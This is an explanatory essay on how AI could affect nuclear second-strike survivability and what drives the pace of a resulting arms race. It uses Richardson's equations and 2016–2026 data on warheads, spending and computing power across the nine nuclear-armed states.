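# What sets the pace of an AI-driven nuclear arms race

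## Nuclear retaliation, what AI could change, and how pace is measured

In an AI-driven nuclear arms race, one nuclear-armed state uses artificial intelligence to get better at finding, disabling or intercepting a rival's nuclear weapons, and the rival responds by building more weapons or protecting those it has. Nine states own nuclear weapons, and they build at very different speeds. China has built three large fields of missile silos within a few years, and by 2025 the US Defense Department judged that more than 100 of those silos held missiles. The United Kingdom began building a new class of nuclear-armed submarine in 2016 and will not have the first in service until the early 2030s. Both facts come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

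The stakes of such a race come from how nuclear deterrence works. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making its consequences unbearable. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating nuclear strike. Striking first against a state with this ability is suicidal, even for an attacker with many more warheads. In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who works on AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet American leaders still have to limit how hard they push Russia on anything it cares about deeply. If Russia lost its ability to retaliate, much of that restraint would disappear.

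### How nuclear forces survive an attack

Military planners therefore worry about survivability, the likelihood that enough of a nuclear force will survive an attack to retaliate. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in work for Harvard's Belfer Center, describe hardening, concealment and redundancy as three methods of achieving it. In 1959 RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* already recommended putting relatively more effort into basing and protection than into missiles and aircraft.

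A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds one missile. Because it is hardened, an attacker has to land a warhead close to it, so destroying a few hundred silos takes at least a few hundred warheads. But a silo cannot move, so anyone with a good satellite can locate it, and precision weapons, including non-nuclear ones, can hit it. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor, argues in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) that this weakness explains why nearly every nuclear power except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles since the 1990s.

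A mobile launcher is a truck that carries and fires a nuclear missile. Its crew can hide it under netting or bridges or in tunnels, and wait for darkness or heavy cloud before driving to the next hiding place. Russia and China have mobile launchers, but the United States does not. Winter-Levy says this is because Americans would not put up with nuclear missiles on their highways.

Missile submarines (SSBNs) are the hardest to find. Radar barely works through seawater, so hunters depend mostly on sound, and designers have spent decades making propellers, hulls and machinery quiet. Submarines are so hard to detect that they have occasionally collided underwater. By Winter-Levy's figure, a single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, enough to rule out victory for the attacker. The United Kingdom keeps its whole nuclear force on submarines.

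Bombers are easy targets on the ground. They survive by taking off when a warning comes or by spreading out over many airfields. In 2025 Ukrainian drones cut Russia's strategic bomber fleet from around 67 to about 60. Kristensen and Korda found from satellite images that Russia dispersed significant numbers of these bombers to three other bases that same year.

### Three ways to undermine retaliation

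Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy for the interview, divides the threats to a second strike into three: an attacker can destroy the weapons, cut them off from the leaders who would order their use, or shoot down the missiles after launch. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, rather than its cities. The most ambitious version is a disarming first strike, or "splendid first strike", which is meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before it can retaliate. A less ambitious policy is damage limitation, in which a state tries to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible but accepts that some will get through.

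An attacker must find the weapons before it can destroy them, and AI is good at searching. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images, intercepted signals and sonar recordings than their analysts can review. Machine learning could combine these sources, so that a faint sound, a small magnetic disturbance and a slight surface wake together suggest a submarine, even if each would be meaningless alone. On land, AI might narrow the area in which a launcher could be, which would help because an attacker with a limited number of warheads cannot bombard whole provinces. None of this gives certainty, and a disarming strike requires near certainty about every submarine, truck and silo at the same moment.

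Cutting the weapons off means attacking nuclear command and control (NC3), the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch. The American version has more than 150 systems. AI could help by finding software flaws that attackers could use to blind early-warning systems or delay orders. Winter-Levy calls this both the most plausible route and the most uncertain one. A delay of minutes or hours might be enough if it gives the attacker time to hit the launchers. But hackers cannot reach some parts of the system. Command bunkers can lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country no longer exists. An attacker also cannot rehearse such a cyberattack on the real network without seeming to start a war.

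A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so a defender has less than that to intercept warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. The attacker can add decoys that resemble warheads on radar and heat sensors and cost much less than the interceptors fired at them. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need data on how the rival's decoys behave, which the rival has a strong incentive to hide or to falsify by staging misleading tests.

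AI could also speed up weapons development, for instance by discovering materials for lighter and more agile interceptors or by suggesting new ways to detect submarines. This contribution is the hardest to judge, but it also matters most for pace, because nearly all the arguments that submarines and launchers are safe assume that their owner will have time to respond.

### Measures and countermeasures

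A technical advance starts a race when the rival responds to it. Suppose one state trains recognition software on pictures of a rival's mobile launchers, which are easy to find because governments parade the launchers in public. The software shrinks the area the state must search. The rival then looks for a countermeasure, meaning a technical or operational fix that restores survivability. It can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks or drive the real ones faster, all of which enlarge the search area again. Or it can buy more missiles, which Bracken considered the most likely response. Whatever the rival does, the first state has a reason to improve its software and sensors, and this cycle can go on for decades without any state coming near a disarming strike.

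An AI-driven nuclear arms race differs from the competition to build the best AI model. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe the United States and China as rivals in a race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could upset the balance that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. But a navy cannot use a better model to track submarines until it has built the model into its sensors, training and routines. Perry World House, a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in November 2026 that how fast militaries integrate AI matters more for efforts to reduce nuclear risk than how fast AI changes.

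Governments have found it easier to answer the separate question of whether a machine should be able to order a nuclear launch. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or a means of enforcement. The arms race could make this problem worse. Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems, so a state that thinks its rivals will soon be able to find its missiles has more reason to automate.

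### Four measures of pace

Pace here means how fast a state adds or changes nuclear forces, and how long it takes to field a response to a new threat. The most familiar measure is the number of warheads and launchers a state adds per year. Most current counts are based on Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Usable" warheads are those in military stockpiles, and "deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The total includes usable warheads and retired ones awaiting dismantling.

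| State | Usable, Jan. 2025 | Usable, Jan. 2026 | Deployed, Jan. 2026 | Total, Jan. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
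| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| All nine | 9,614 | 9,745 | 4,012 | 12,187 |

The long trend in usable warheads is upward. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports nine yearly rises in a row and 473 more warheads than in 2017. A single year's change is much less reliable. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 warheads added worldwide between the two columns, and most of the Russian increase comes from a revised estimate of its warheads for shorter-range weapons. Which state is growing fastest also depends on the measure. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) names China as the country expanding its arsenal fastest, which fits the number of warheads added if the Russian revision is set aside. In percentage terms, China's arsenal grew by about 3 percent, India's by nearly 6 and North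 Korea's by 20.

By January 2026 China had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but about a seventh of Russia's usable warheads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites a US count of 300 Chinese launchers for intermediate-range missiles, 50 more than a year earlier. China's new silo fields have room for up to 320 launchers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An empty silo costs much less than a full one, but an enemy may still use a warhead on it, so a launcher count can overstate an arsenal's power and still be a fair guide to its survivability. All these numbers are also becoming less certain. Britain stopped publishing its figures in 2021 and France in 2026, and New START, the last treaty that required Russia and the United States to exchange data, expired in February 2026.

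Nuclear spending as a share of national income shows how much effort a state is putting into its arsenal. *Premeditated* (2026), an annual estimate by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), puts American nuclear spending in 2025 at $69.2 billion, more than the other eight nuclear-armed states combined. That is a little over 0.2 percent of an economy of around $30 trillion. But higher spending does not immediately add weapons. American spending rose 22 percent in 2025 and British spending 17 percent, and neither country's usable stockpile grew.

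The measure hardly works for China. China publishes no reliable nuclear budget, so ICAN assumes that 4 percent of its military spending goes to nuclear weapons, based on estimates from 2011 and 2020. Both estimates predate the public discovery of the silo fields. A Chinese crash nuclear programme would not change ICAN's figure unless the whole military budget also rose. Nuclear spending figures for any country may also omit satellite networks and data centres that help to find missiles.

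The most relevant measure of pace in a race is the time between a state perceiving a threat and fielding a response. If the threat arrives first, the state faces a window of vulnerability until its response is in place. Large programmes suggest that such windows could be long. Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost, and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. However, both missiles replace ageing weapons and were not designed as responses to AI. Camouflage netting and decoy trucks could appear within weeks, but there would be no contract or launch ceremony to help outsiders date them. The start of the interval is just as hard to date, because the evidence of when a government began to fear for its forces is usually in a classified assessment.

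States can change their alert posture faster than they can build weapons or infrastructure. Russia and the United States own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda place on high alert. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but the US Defense Department believes it is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Outsiders see little of this directly. The estimate of 34 deployed Chinese warheads relies on American intelligence, and no public evidence shows that the missiles in the new silos carry nuclear warheads. A heightened alert may also be a drill or a response to a brief crisis.

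All four measures mostly capture the hider's part of the race, the silos and extra warheads, and miss the seeker's progress. Bracken warned in 2020 that much of the new arms race would be "hidden in algorithms, data centers, and computers". During the Cold War satellites could count enemy missiles, with difficulty, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its software can find. The American stockpile did not change in 2025. If American software for tracking mobile missiles improved greatly that year, no published table would show it, and a rival that reacted by building silos would look like the only one racing. The measures also can't separate a response to AI from a response to older worries such as missile defence.

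### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why some states move faster than others. The economic explanation is that a state moves as fast as its wealth, industry and skilled workforce allow. Another is the availability of countermeasures, since a state that can hide its weapons cheaply and quickly has less need to build more. A third is domestic politics, in which leaders, armed services, weapons makers and legislatures push programmes forward or delay them, sometimes with little regard for the threat. The last is international politics, in which rivalries, alliances and the presence or absence of treaties determine how urgently a state acts.

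## A simple model of how fast rivals build

Wealth, countermeasures and politics all affect a nuclear build-up at the same time, and a simple model helps to separate their effects. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Ron Smith (2020) ranks Richardson's model as one of the two most influential approaches to modelling arms races. The other is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides arm although both would be better off if neither did.

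Richardson's model has one equation for each of two rival states, X and Y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the sizes of the two arsenals, and dx/dt is the speed at which X's arsenal grows. The term ky is X's reaction to its rival. If k is 0.20, X adds 20 weapons a year for every 100 that Y has. The term −ax is the burden of X's own arms, which use up money, skilled workers and public patience. If a is 0.30, every 100 weapons X owns reduce the number it adds each year by 30. The constant g is the rate at which X would build if neither side had weapons, out of hostility or ambition, and it can be negative between friendly states. For Y, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

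Whether the race levels off depends on how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, relative to the burden of its own. Suppose Y adds one weapon and keeps it. X then builds until the burden of its new weapons cancels out its reaction, which happens after k/a extra weapons. Y responds to each of those with l/b more of its own, so its original weapon leads it to build kl/ab more. If that number is below one, each round of building is smaller than the last and the race settles. This requires ab to be greater than kl, which Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. Hostility is not part of the condition, so even states that loathe each other can reach a ceiling, and mildly hostile states cannot if they react strongly enough to each other.

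### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, with arsenals counted in weapons and time in years. Each row uses the values in the top row except for the changes it lists.

| Case | Yearly growth when both have 50 | Where the arsenals settle |
|---|---|---|
| k = l = 0.20, a = b = 0.30, g = h = 10 | 5 | 100 each |
| Stronger reactions: k = l = 0.25 | 7.5 | 200 each |
| More hostility: g = h = 20 | 15 | 200 each |
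| Heavier burden for Y only: b = 0.50 | X gains 5, Y loses 5 | X about 64, Y about 45 |
| Reactions exceed burdens: k = l = 0.35 | 12.5 | No ceiling |

In the top row, a state with 50 weapons adds 10 a year in reaction to its rival and 10 out of hostility, but forgoes 15 because of the burden, so its arsenal grows by 5. Growth slows as the arsenals get bigger and stops at 100. Raising k and l from 0.20 to 0.25 doubles that ceiling. Above 0.30 there is no ceiling, and the arsenals grow faster every year.

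Doubling the hostility also produces a ceiling of 200, but the two states approach it about twice as fast as they do when stronger reactions produce the same ceiling. They close half of the remaining gap about every 7 years instead of every 14.

The heavier burden on Y slows both states. X settles near 64 weapons instead of 100, although nothing about X has changed, because it has less to react to. A third state can have the opposite effect. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair would be stable alone. If a third identical state joins the race in the top row, each state reacts to two rivals, its combined reaction of 0.40 exceeds its burden of 0.30, and the arsenals no longer level off. This is a concern because the United States, Russia and China all watch one another.

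### Where the four explanations fit

The four explanations for pace correspond roughly to different terms in the equations, though this is an interpretation, not Richardson's own. Economic capacity lowers the burden, a or b, because a rich state gives up less for each weapon. Cheap countermeasures lower the reaction, k or l, because a state that can defeat a rival's new satellites with netting and decoys has less need to add warheads. Domestic and international politics affect both the constant term and the reaction. An air force raises g if it wants a new missile whatever the enemy does, and raises k if it wins funding by pointing to enemy missiles. A hostile relationship between governments can raise both, partly through the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe.

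Richardson thought of a and b as fatigue, but Smith points out that they could equally measure how quickly a state adjusts towards the force it wants, or how slowly its bureaucracy moves. The equation is the same in each case, so even a perfect estimate of a would not show whether a state builds slowly for economic reasons, such as poverty, or domestic ones, such as ministries obstructing each other.

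The two sides in an AI-driven race also compete with different capabilities. If Y is hunting for X's mobile launchers, X may care less about how many warheads Y has than about how well Y can search. Richardson's equations allow for this, since x and y need not measure the same thing. Smith gives the historical example of castle designers racing against the makers of siege equipment. But the ability to find mobile launchers has no obvious unit, unlike a stockpile of warheads, which can be counted.

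### How well the equations fit real races

Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. If both sides have the same reaction k and the same burden a, adding the two equations gives:

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + (g + h)

A graph of yearly growth against total spending should then be a straight line. The four countries' military spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the four yearly increases lay very close to a line. Richardson wrote that he was "incredulous about the marvelously good fit" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point*, 2016). The line sloped upwards, meaning that reactions were stronger than burdens, and it crossed zero growth at £194 million. That figure is the model's tipping point, below which spending shrinks and above which it grows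 at an increasing rate.

The fit is consistent with action and reaction but can't establish it, because it rests on only four points. Smith adds that the same acceleration could come from arms industries pushing up spending inside each country, or from both sides reacting to a third country.

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, supported this idea. In remarks reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2014), he argued that one side's nuclear build-up, even if it is still only a realistic possibility, will "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He also described a "mad momentum" that pushes governments to buy any nuclear weapon that works. In Richardson's model, that pressure belongs in the constant.

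Most statistical studies of the United States and the Soviet Union did not find the pattern McNamara described. They suggested that both countries bought arms overwhelmingly for internal reasons, according to Aboughoushe's 1992 dissertation, *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*. RAND's *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977) re-estimated a model of the American, Soviet and Chinese defence budgets after the CIA revised its figures for Soviet spending. It tried two statistical techniques, but neither produced estimates that could help to choose an American strategy, and it recommended modelling specific areas of military competition instead.

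Aboughoushe did this by treating the arms race as several smaller races between particular weapons. The two superpowers reacted to each other in warheads on submarines between 1972 and 1987. They also interacted strongly, though not equally, in warheads on intercontinental missiles between 1960 and 1971. There was no interaction in total strategic warheads. Adding all the weapons together could hide a reaction that concerns only one type, which is a plausible reason for the earlier failures. But each test uses fewer than 20 yearly figures, and a researcher can choose the weapon, the period and the form of the equation. Smith warns that researchers can keep searching until the result confirms what they already believed.

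The timing of reactions may be another reason simple tests fail. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, analysed both superpowers' military spending and diplomatic hostility, along with American national income. Their results were consistent with each state trying to anticipate the other's behaviour. After a shock, spending in both countries rose and fell in cycles, and the American cycle was shorter. A test that assumes one budget follows the other at a fixed interval could easily miss this kind of connection.

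The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2021), a critic of arms control, draws a stronger conclusion from the same history. It denies that the United States led an action-reaction race, citing cases in which the Soviet Union did nothing after an American move and others in which it built while the United States held back. Such cases refute McNamara's claim that one side's buildup necessarily triggers a reaction from the other. They count less against Richardson's model, because in it a state with enough ambition of its own keeps building when its rival stops.

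India and Pakistan provide the best evidence for the model. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2008), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, describe them as one of the few pairs of countries for which researchers have found consistent signs of a Richardson-type race. But they also cite the political scientist Ido Oren, who found that the apparent race disappears in an analysis based on how hostile the two countries are to each other. Smith reports that the relationship between the two military budgets held from 1962 to 1997 and then seemed to break down, at about the time both countries openly became nuclear powers. This may be because a state with a nuclear deterrent has less need to match its neighbour's conventional forces, but the timing alone does not prove it.

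Dunne and colleagues also examined military spending in a sample drawn from 136 countries between 1988 and 2003. Spending by a country's rivals had only a small effect, which they could not distinguish from zero. When they left out most members of the Cold War alliances, spending by the wider group of neighbours and regional powers that affect a country's security had a clear effect. Governments may react more to their whole region than to a single enemy. But these figures cover entire military budgets, and nuclear weapons account for only a small part of most of them, so a nuclear race could go on without showing up in the data.

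The statistical record is too weak to support forecasts of the next race based on values of k and a from past ones. The model is more useful for checking whether an argument about pace is consistent, for example whether it explains a faster race, a higher ceiling or both.

### Why the Cold War build-up slowed

Paul Bracken raises a different objection in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute), arguing that the Cold War race came in bursts and pauses rather than as a steady exchange in which each side tried to top the other's last move. In the 1950s the United States did everything it could to enlarge its nuclear forces, but by the mid-1960s it was pursuing restraint and arms control. With constant k, a and g, Richardson's equations produce a smooth curve with no such change of direction.

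Bracken attributes the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s to the United States running out of useful targets. It could already destroy every fixed target in the Soviet Union many times over, and American reconnaissance could not find moving ones, so extra warheads had nothing to hit. Policymakers concluded that spending more on strategic weapons was futile. Richardson had said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and on Bracken's account that condition did not hold for American officials.

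In the model, this would mean that k falls as arsenals grow, because each additional weapon is worth less than the one before. Bracken still holds that each side's Cold War arsenal grew overwhelmingly because the other's did, with domestic politics playing a smaller part. The pause was incomplete if Aboughoushe is right that the superpowers were still reacting to each other's submarine warheads from 1972 onwards.

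The explanation matters for AI because the limit it describes was on the ability to find targets. If AI lets a state find mobile launchers, each one becomes a target that could justify another warhead. Bracken therefore expects better reconnaissance to drive the new race more than additional enemy missiles will.

### What the equations leave out

Richardson's model assumes that states respond instantly, but real states need time to notice a threat, agree on a response and build it. Faria and Martynyuk show that delay alone can destabilize a balance. If each state responds to its rival and to its own burden with the same lag, then with the values in the top row of the worked example, a lag of more than about 3.1 years makes the arsenals swing around 100 in widening cycles instead of settling there.

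The equations also assume that each state knows what the other has. Governments react to estimates, so the y in X's equation should be X's estimate of Y's arsenal. Secrecy can make that estimate too high or too low, so X may build in response to weapons that do not exist, or fail to build while Y pulls ahead. During the 1960 American presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that a "missile gap" had left the United States behind the Soviet Union, but satellites later showed that the gap did not exist. American defense secretaries then repeatedly underestimated how large the Soviet missile and bomber forces would become, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) found by checking their forecasts to Congress.

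The model also omits the quality of weapons. Bracken considers accuracy the most important driver of the Cold War missile race, because doubling a missile's accuracy makes it about four times as lethal against a hardened target. A state could do this without adding any missiles to x. Better procedures can have a similar effect. In the early 2000s American forces often took 24 to 48 hours to hit a target with a cruise missile after finding it, and by then the target had often moved. Faster reviews and better handling of information cut the delay to an hour or less, which Bracken reckons was worth far more than buying another 100 missiles.

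## The case that economic capacity sets the pace

The economic explanation starts with what a nuclear force requires: plutonium or enriched uranium, rocket motors, submarine hulls, and people trained to assemble and maintain them. A state short of any of these builds slowly, however frightened its leaders are. In Richardson's equations, wealth reduces the burden of a state's own arms. If two states learn on the same day that a rival can track their mobile launchers, the richer one should have a response in place sooner.

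AI strengthens the argument by making the race more expensive to take part in. In a 2020 study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Bracken argues that no single sensor will find mobile missiles. The searcher has to observe each launcher repeatedly through drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and satellites, use AI to direct the search and identify locations, and send those locations to fast missiles. Bracken compares this with Uber, which needs a phone network, a digital map and a payment system to work together. A state that pays for half of such a system gets much less than half the benefit. If it has satellites but no data centres, it collects pictures that nobody has time to examine, and if it has both, it still needs engineers to connect them to its weapons.

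Bracken found three states sharply increasing their investment in searching for military targets. The United States was looking for missiles in North Korea, Iran and elsewhere, China mainly wanted to track ships and aircraft, and Russia wanted to disrupt NATO's ability to move forces into Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine. The other six nuclear-armed states may be unable to afford the same kind of search. Hiding can become expensive too, because a state whose cheap netting stops working may turn next to building a class of missile submarines.

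If economic capacity sets the pace, richer states should have added more weapons than poorer ones, and more money should mean shorter delays. The record of the past ten years doesn't support either prediction very well.

### The nine states compared

The military spending figures below come from *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (SIPRI, 2026). Dividing them by SIPRI's figures for military spending as a share of gross domestic product gives each state's approximate national income. North Korea's figures instead come from ICAN, which starts from South Korea's estimate of the North's income in 2024, about $31 billion, and assumes that the military takes 35 percent of it. The nuclear spending estimates are also ICAN's. The counts of usable warheads come from two editions of the same SIPRI chapter, by Kristensen and Korda (2026) and by Kile and Kristensen (2016).

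| State | National income, 2025 ($ trillion) | Military spending, 2025 ($ billion) | Nuclear spending, 2025 ($ billion) | Nuclear spending as % of income | Usable warheads, 2016 | Usable warheads, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 | 954 | 69.2 | 0.22 | 4,500 | 3,700 | −800 |
| China | 20 | 336 | 13.5 | 0.07 | 260 | 620 | +360 |
| India | 4.0 | 92 | 2.8 | 0.07 | 100–120 | 190 | +70 to +90 |
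| United Kingdom | 3.7 | 89 | 12.6 | 0.34 | 215 | 225 | +10 |
| France | 3.4 | 68 | 7.7 | 0.23 | 290 | 290 | 0 |
| Russia | 2.5 | 190 | 9.5 | 0.38 | 4,490 | 4,400 | −90 |
| Israel | 0.62 | 48 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Pakistan | 0.41 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 110–130 | 170 | +40 to +60 |
| North Korea | 0.03 | 11 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 10 | 60 | +50 |

Ranking the nine nuclear-armed states by national income and by warheads added gives a correlation of about −0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. China and India fit the economic view, because they have the second and third largest economies of the nine and added the most warheads. But the United States, which has the largest economy, cut its usable stockpile by 800, and North Korea, with about a thousandth of American income, added five times as many warheads as Britain.

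Growth in military budgets is no better a guide. Between 2016 and 2025, Russian military spending rose by 96 percent after inflation and Israeli spending by 120 percent, the largest increases among the eight nuclear-armed states for which SIPRI has figures. Their nuclear arsenals hardly changed, because both were paying for conventional wars.

Nuclear weapons are also cheap relative to national income. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states spend less than 0.4 percent of their income on them, so most could double their programmes without straining the whole economy. Only North Korea might be near a limit, and its figure of 2.1 percent comes directly from ICAN's assumptions about the size of its military budget and the share spent on nuclear weapons. The military budget is a more serious constraint than national income, because nuclear weapons compete with tanks and aircraft for it. By ICAN's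 estimates, they take 14 percent of military spending in Britain, 11 percent in France, 7 percent in the United States and 5 percent in Russia. But governments can change the size of a military budget and how they divide it.

North Korea alone disproves the strict claim that only rich states can keep up a nuclear build-up, but the nine cases can't show how much money matters. With so few states, a correlation would have to be around 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The cases also aren't independent, since India and Pakistan watch each other, and a treaty limited American and Russian deployments for the whole decade. The United States and Russia also began the decade with thousands of warheads left over from the Cold War. The table leaves out every state that never built a bomb because it couldn't afford one, and money may have its largest effect on those states.

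The figures have several problems, but correcting them would not change the order enough to make wealth a good predictor of growth. ICAN uses the same fixed-share method for Pakistan and North Korea as for China, so these estimates rise with the military budget whatever happens to the nuclear programme. For Israel, it raises the 2022 military budget by 7 percent and takes 5 percent of the result, which leaves out most of the increase caused by the recent wars. The increases of ten warheads in Britain and Israel may reflect revised estimates rather than new warheads. In 2016 Kile and Kristensen found no public evidence that North Korea had an operational warhead. Market exchange rates understate what Russia, India and Pakistan can buy, because they pay their engineers and builders much less than American firms do. The income figures are also rough, since the International Monetary Fund estimates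 for 2026 reported by Upstox (2026), a broker's news page, are about 5 percent higher for the United States and China and 15 percent higher for Britain.

A flat decade can also end suddenly. France's usable stockpile stayed at 290 throughout, and in March 2026 its president ordered an increase.

### Late programmes in the United States

The American replacement programmes are the clearest evidence that high spending does not ensure speed. Sentinel, the new land-based missile, was expected to cost about $141 billion when the Defense Department reviewed it in July 2024. Kristensen and Korda attribute its cost overrun of about 81 percent to poor work by contractors and unrealistic early estimates of the programme's requirements. They add that officials approved it after dismissing alternatives that seemed workable and might have been much cheaper. Minuteman III, the missile it replaces, was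 due to retire in the mid-2030s but will now have to serve until at least 2050.

The first Columbia-class missile submarine is about 17 months late, and the US Navy will have to extend the lives of up to five of the older submarines that the class is replacing. In 2025 the United States allocated $9.9 billion to the Columbia programme, according to SIPRI. That is slightly more than ICAN's estimate of what Russia spent on its entire nuclear force that year.

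A third bottleneck is the plutonium pit, the hollow core that starts the explosion in a modern warhead. The United States lost its ability to make pits in quantity when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stopped production in 1989. Congress later set a target of 80 new pits a year by 2030, and in 2021 the agency responsible for warheads admitted that it would miss the date. Restoring production has meant rebuilding specialised facilities and training people to work with plutonium, and a larger budget doesn't speed up either by much.

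*The Arsenal of Democracy*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes similar problems in conventional weapons. Only a few American companies make rocket motors. Expanding production takes special equipment and trained workers, and subcontractors won't invest in either without firm orders. Since the Cold War the United States has bought fewer but more capable weapons, while China has kept spare factory capacity for a crisis. Nuclear programmes use some of the same suppliers. The two shipyards that build the Columbia class also build attack submarines, for which the United States allocated another $13.9 billion in 2025.

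The economic view fits these delays better, and is more plausible, when it measures capacity in shipyards, suppliers and welders rather than in dollars. That version is harder to test, because no institute publishes comparable counts of skilled nuclear workers in the nine nuclear-armed countries. It also doesn't explain why the United States, with a $31 trillion economy, let these industries shrink.

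The fastest way for the United States to enlarge its deployed force is to load stored warheads onto missiles it already has, which needs hardly any new production. Kristensen and Korda count about 400 warheads in storage for its land-based missiles and more than 900 for its submarine missiles. The land-based missiles now carry one warhead each, but half of them can carry up to three. Each submarine missile carries four or five, and an earlier treaty counted it as carrying eight. Nearly 20,000 plutonium pits from old weapons are also stored in Texas. The United States paid for this reserve decades ago, so how quickly it could add deployed warheads today depends more on its past spending than on its present wealth.

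### War and sanctions in Russia

Russia's military spending reached 7.5 percent of national income in 2025 and a fifth of all government spending, the highest share that SIPRI has recorded for the country. Western sanctions have forced its arms industry to buy advanced components from new suppliers, who charge more. Russia has turned to large numbers of cheaper weapons, especially drones, to keep down the cost of the war in Ukraine.

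Kristensen and Korda attribute the slow pace of Russia's nuclear modernisation to sanctions, poor industrial performance and the demand for conventional weapons. The Sarmat heavy missile is more than eight years late. Far more of its test launches have failed than succeeded, and a failure in 2025 badly damaged its launch site. New bombers are also late, and Russia cannot quickly replace the bombers that Ukrainian drones damaged.

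But Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era missiles and submarines. In October 2025 it tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia says flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. It has also deployed a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, in Belarus. The failures are concentrated in the most ambitious designs, and Russia is still producing proven ones.

It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from a lack of money. Russia classifies about 79 percent of its national defence budget, so outsiders can't see what it has moved from missiles to drones. The United States predicted in 2020 that Russia would greatly increase its stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons, but SIPRI reports that this has still not happened. Economic strain could explain that, but so could a decision that the existing stock was large enough.

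### Who has the computing power

Governments do not reveal how much computing power their militaries use to search for missiles, so the best substitute is each country's total computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 large AI computing systems. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in the dataset and China had about 15 percent. All other countries together had about 10 percent, including the seven other nuclear-armed states and rich non-nuclear states such as Japan and Germany.

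The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their systems while American export controls restrict their access to advanced chips. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, and the data is more than a year and a half old. But the gap between the top two and everyone else is so wide that it would probably remain with better data.

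This division of computing power bears almost no relation to the division of warheads. Russia has a tiny share of the world's AI computing power but the largest nuclear arsenal, which is possible because building a warhead does not require a modern data centre. Computing power should matter more to a state searching for an adversary's weapons than to one hiding its own.

Even for a state searching for another's missiles, computing power may not be the scarcest resource. Software that recognises a truck in a satellite picture needs much less computing than a general-purpose language model. The search requires more computing when a military wants to examine every new image of a large country within minutes and compare it with intercepted signals and radar. A state with modest computing power might be able to watch a few roads near known missile bases, but not a whole continent.

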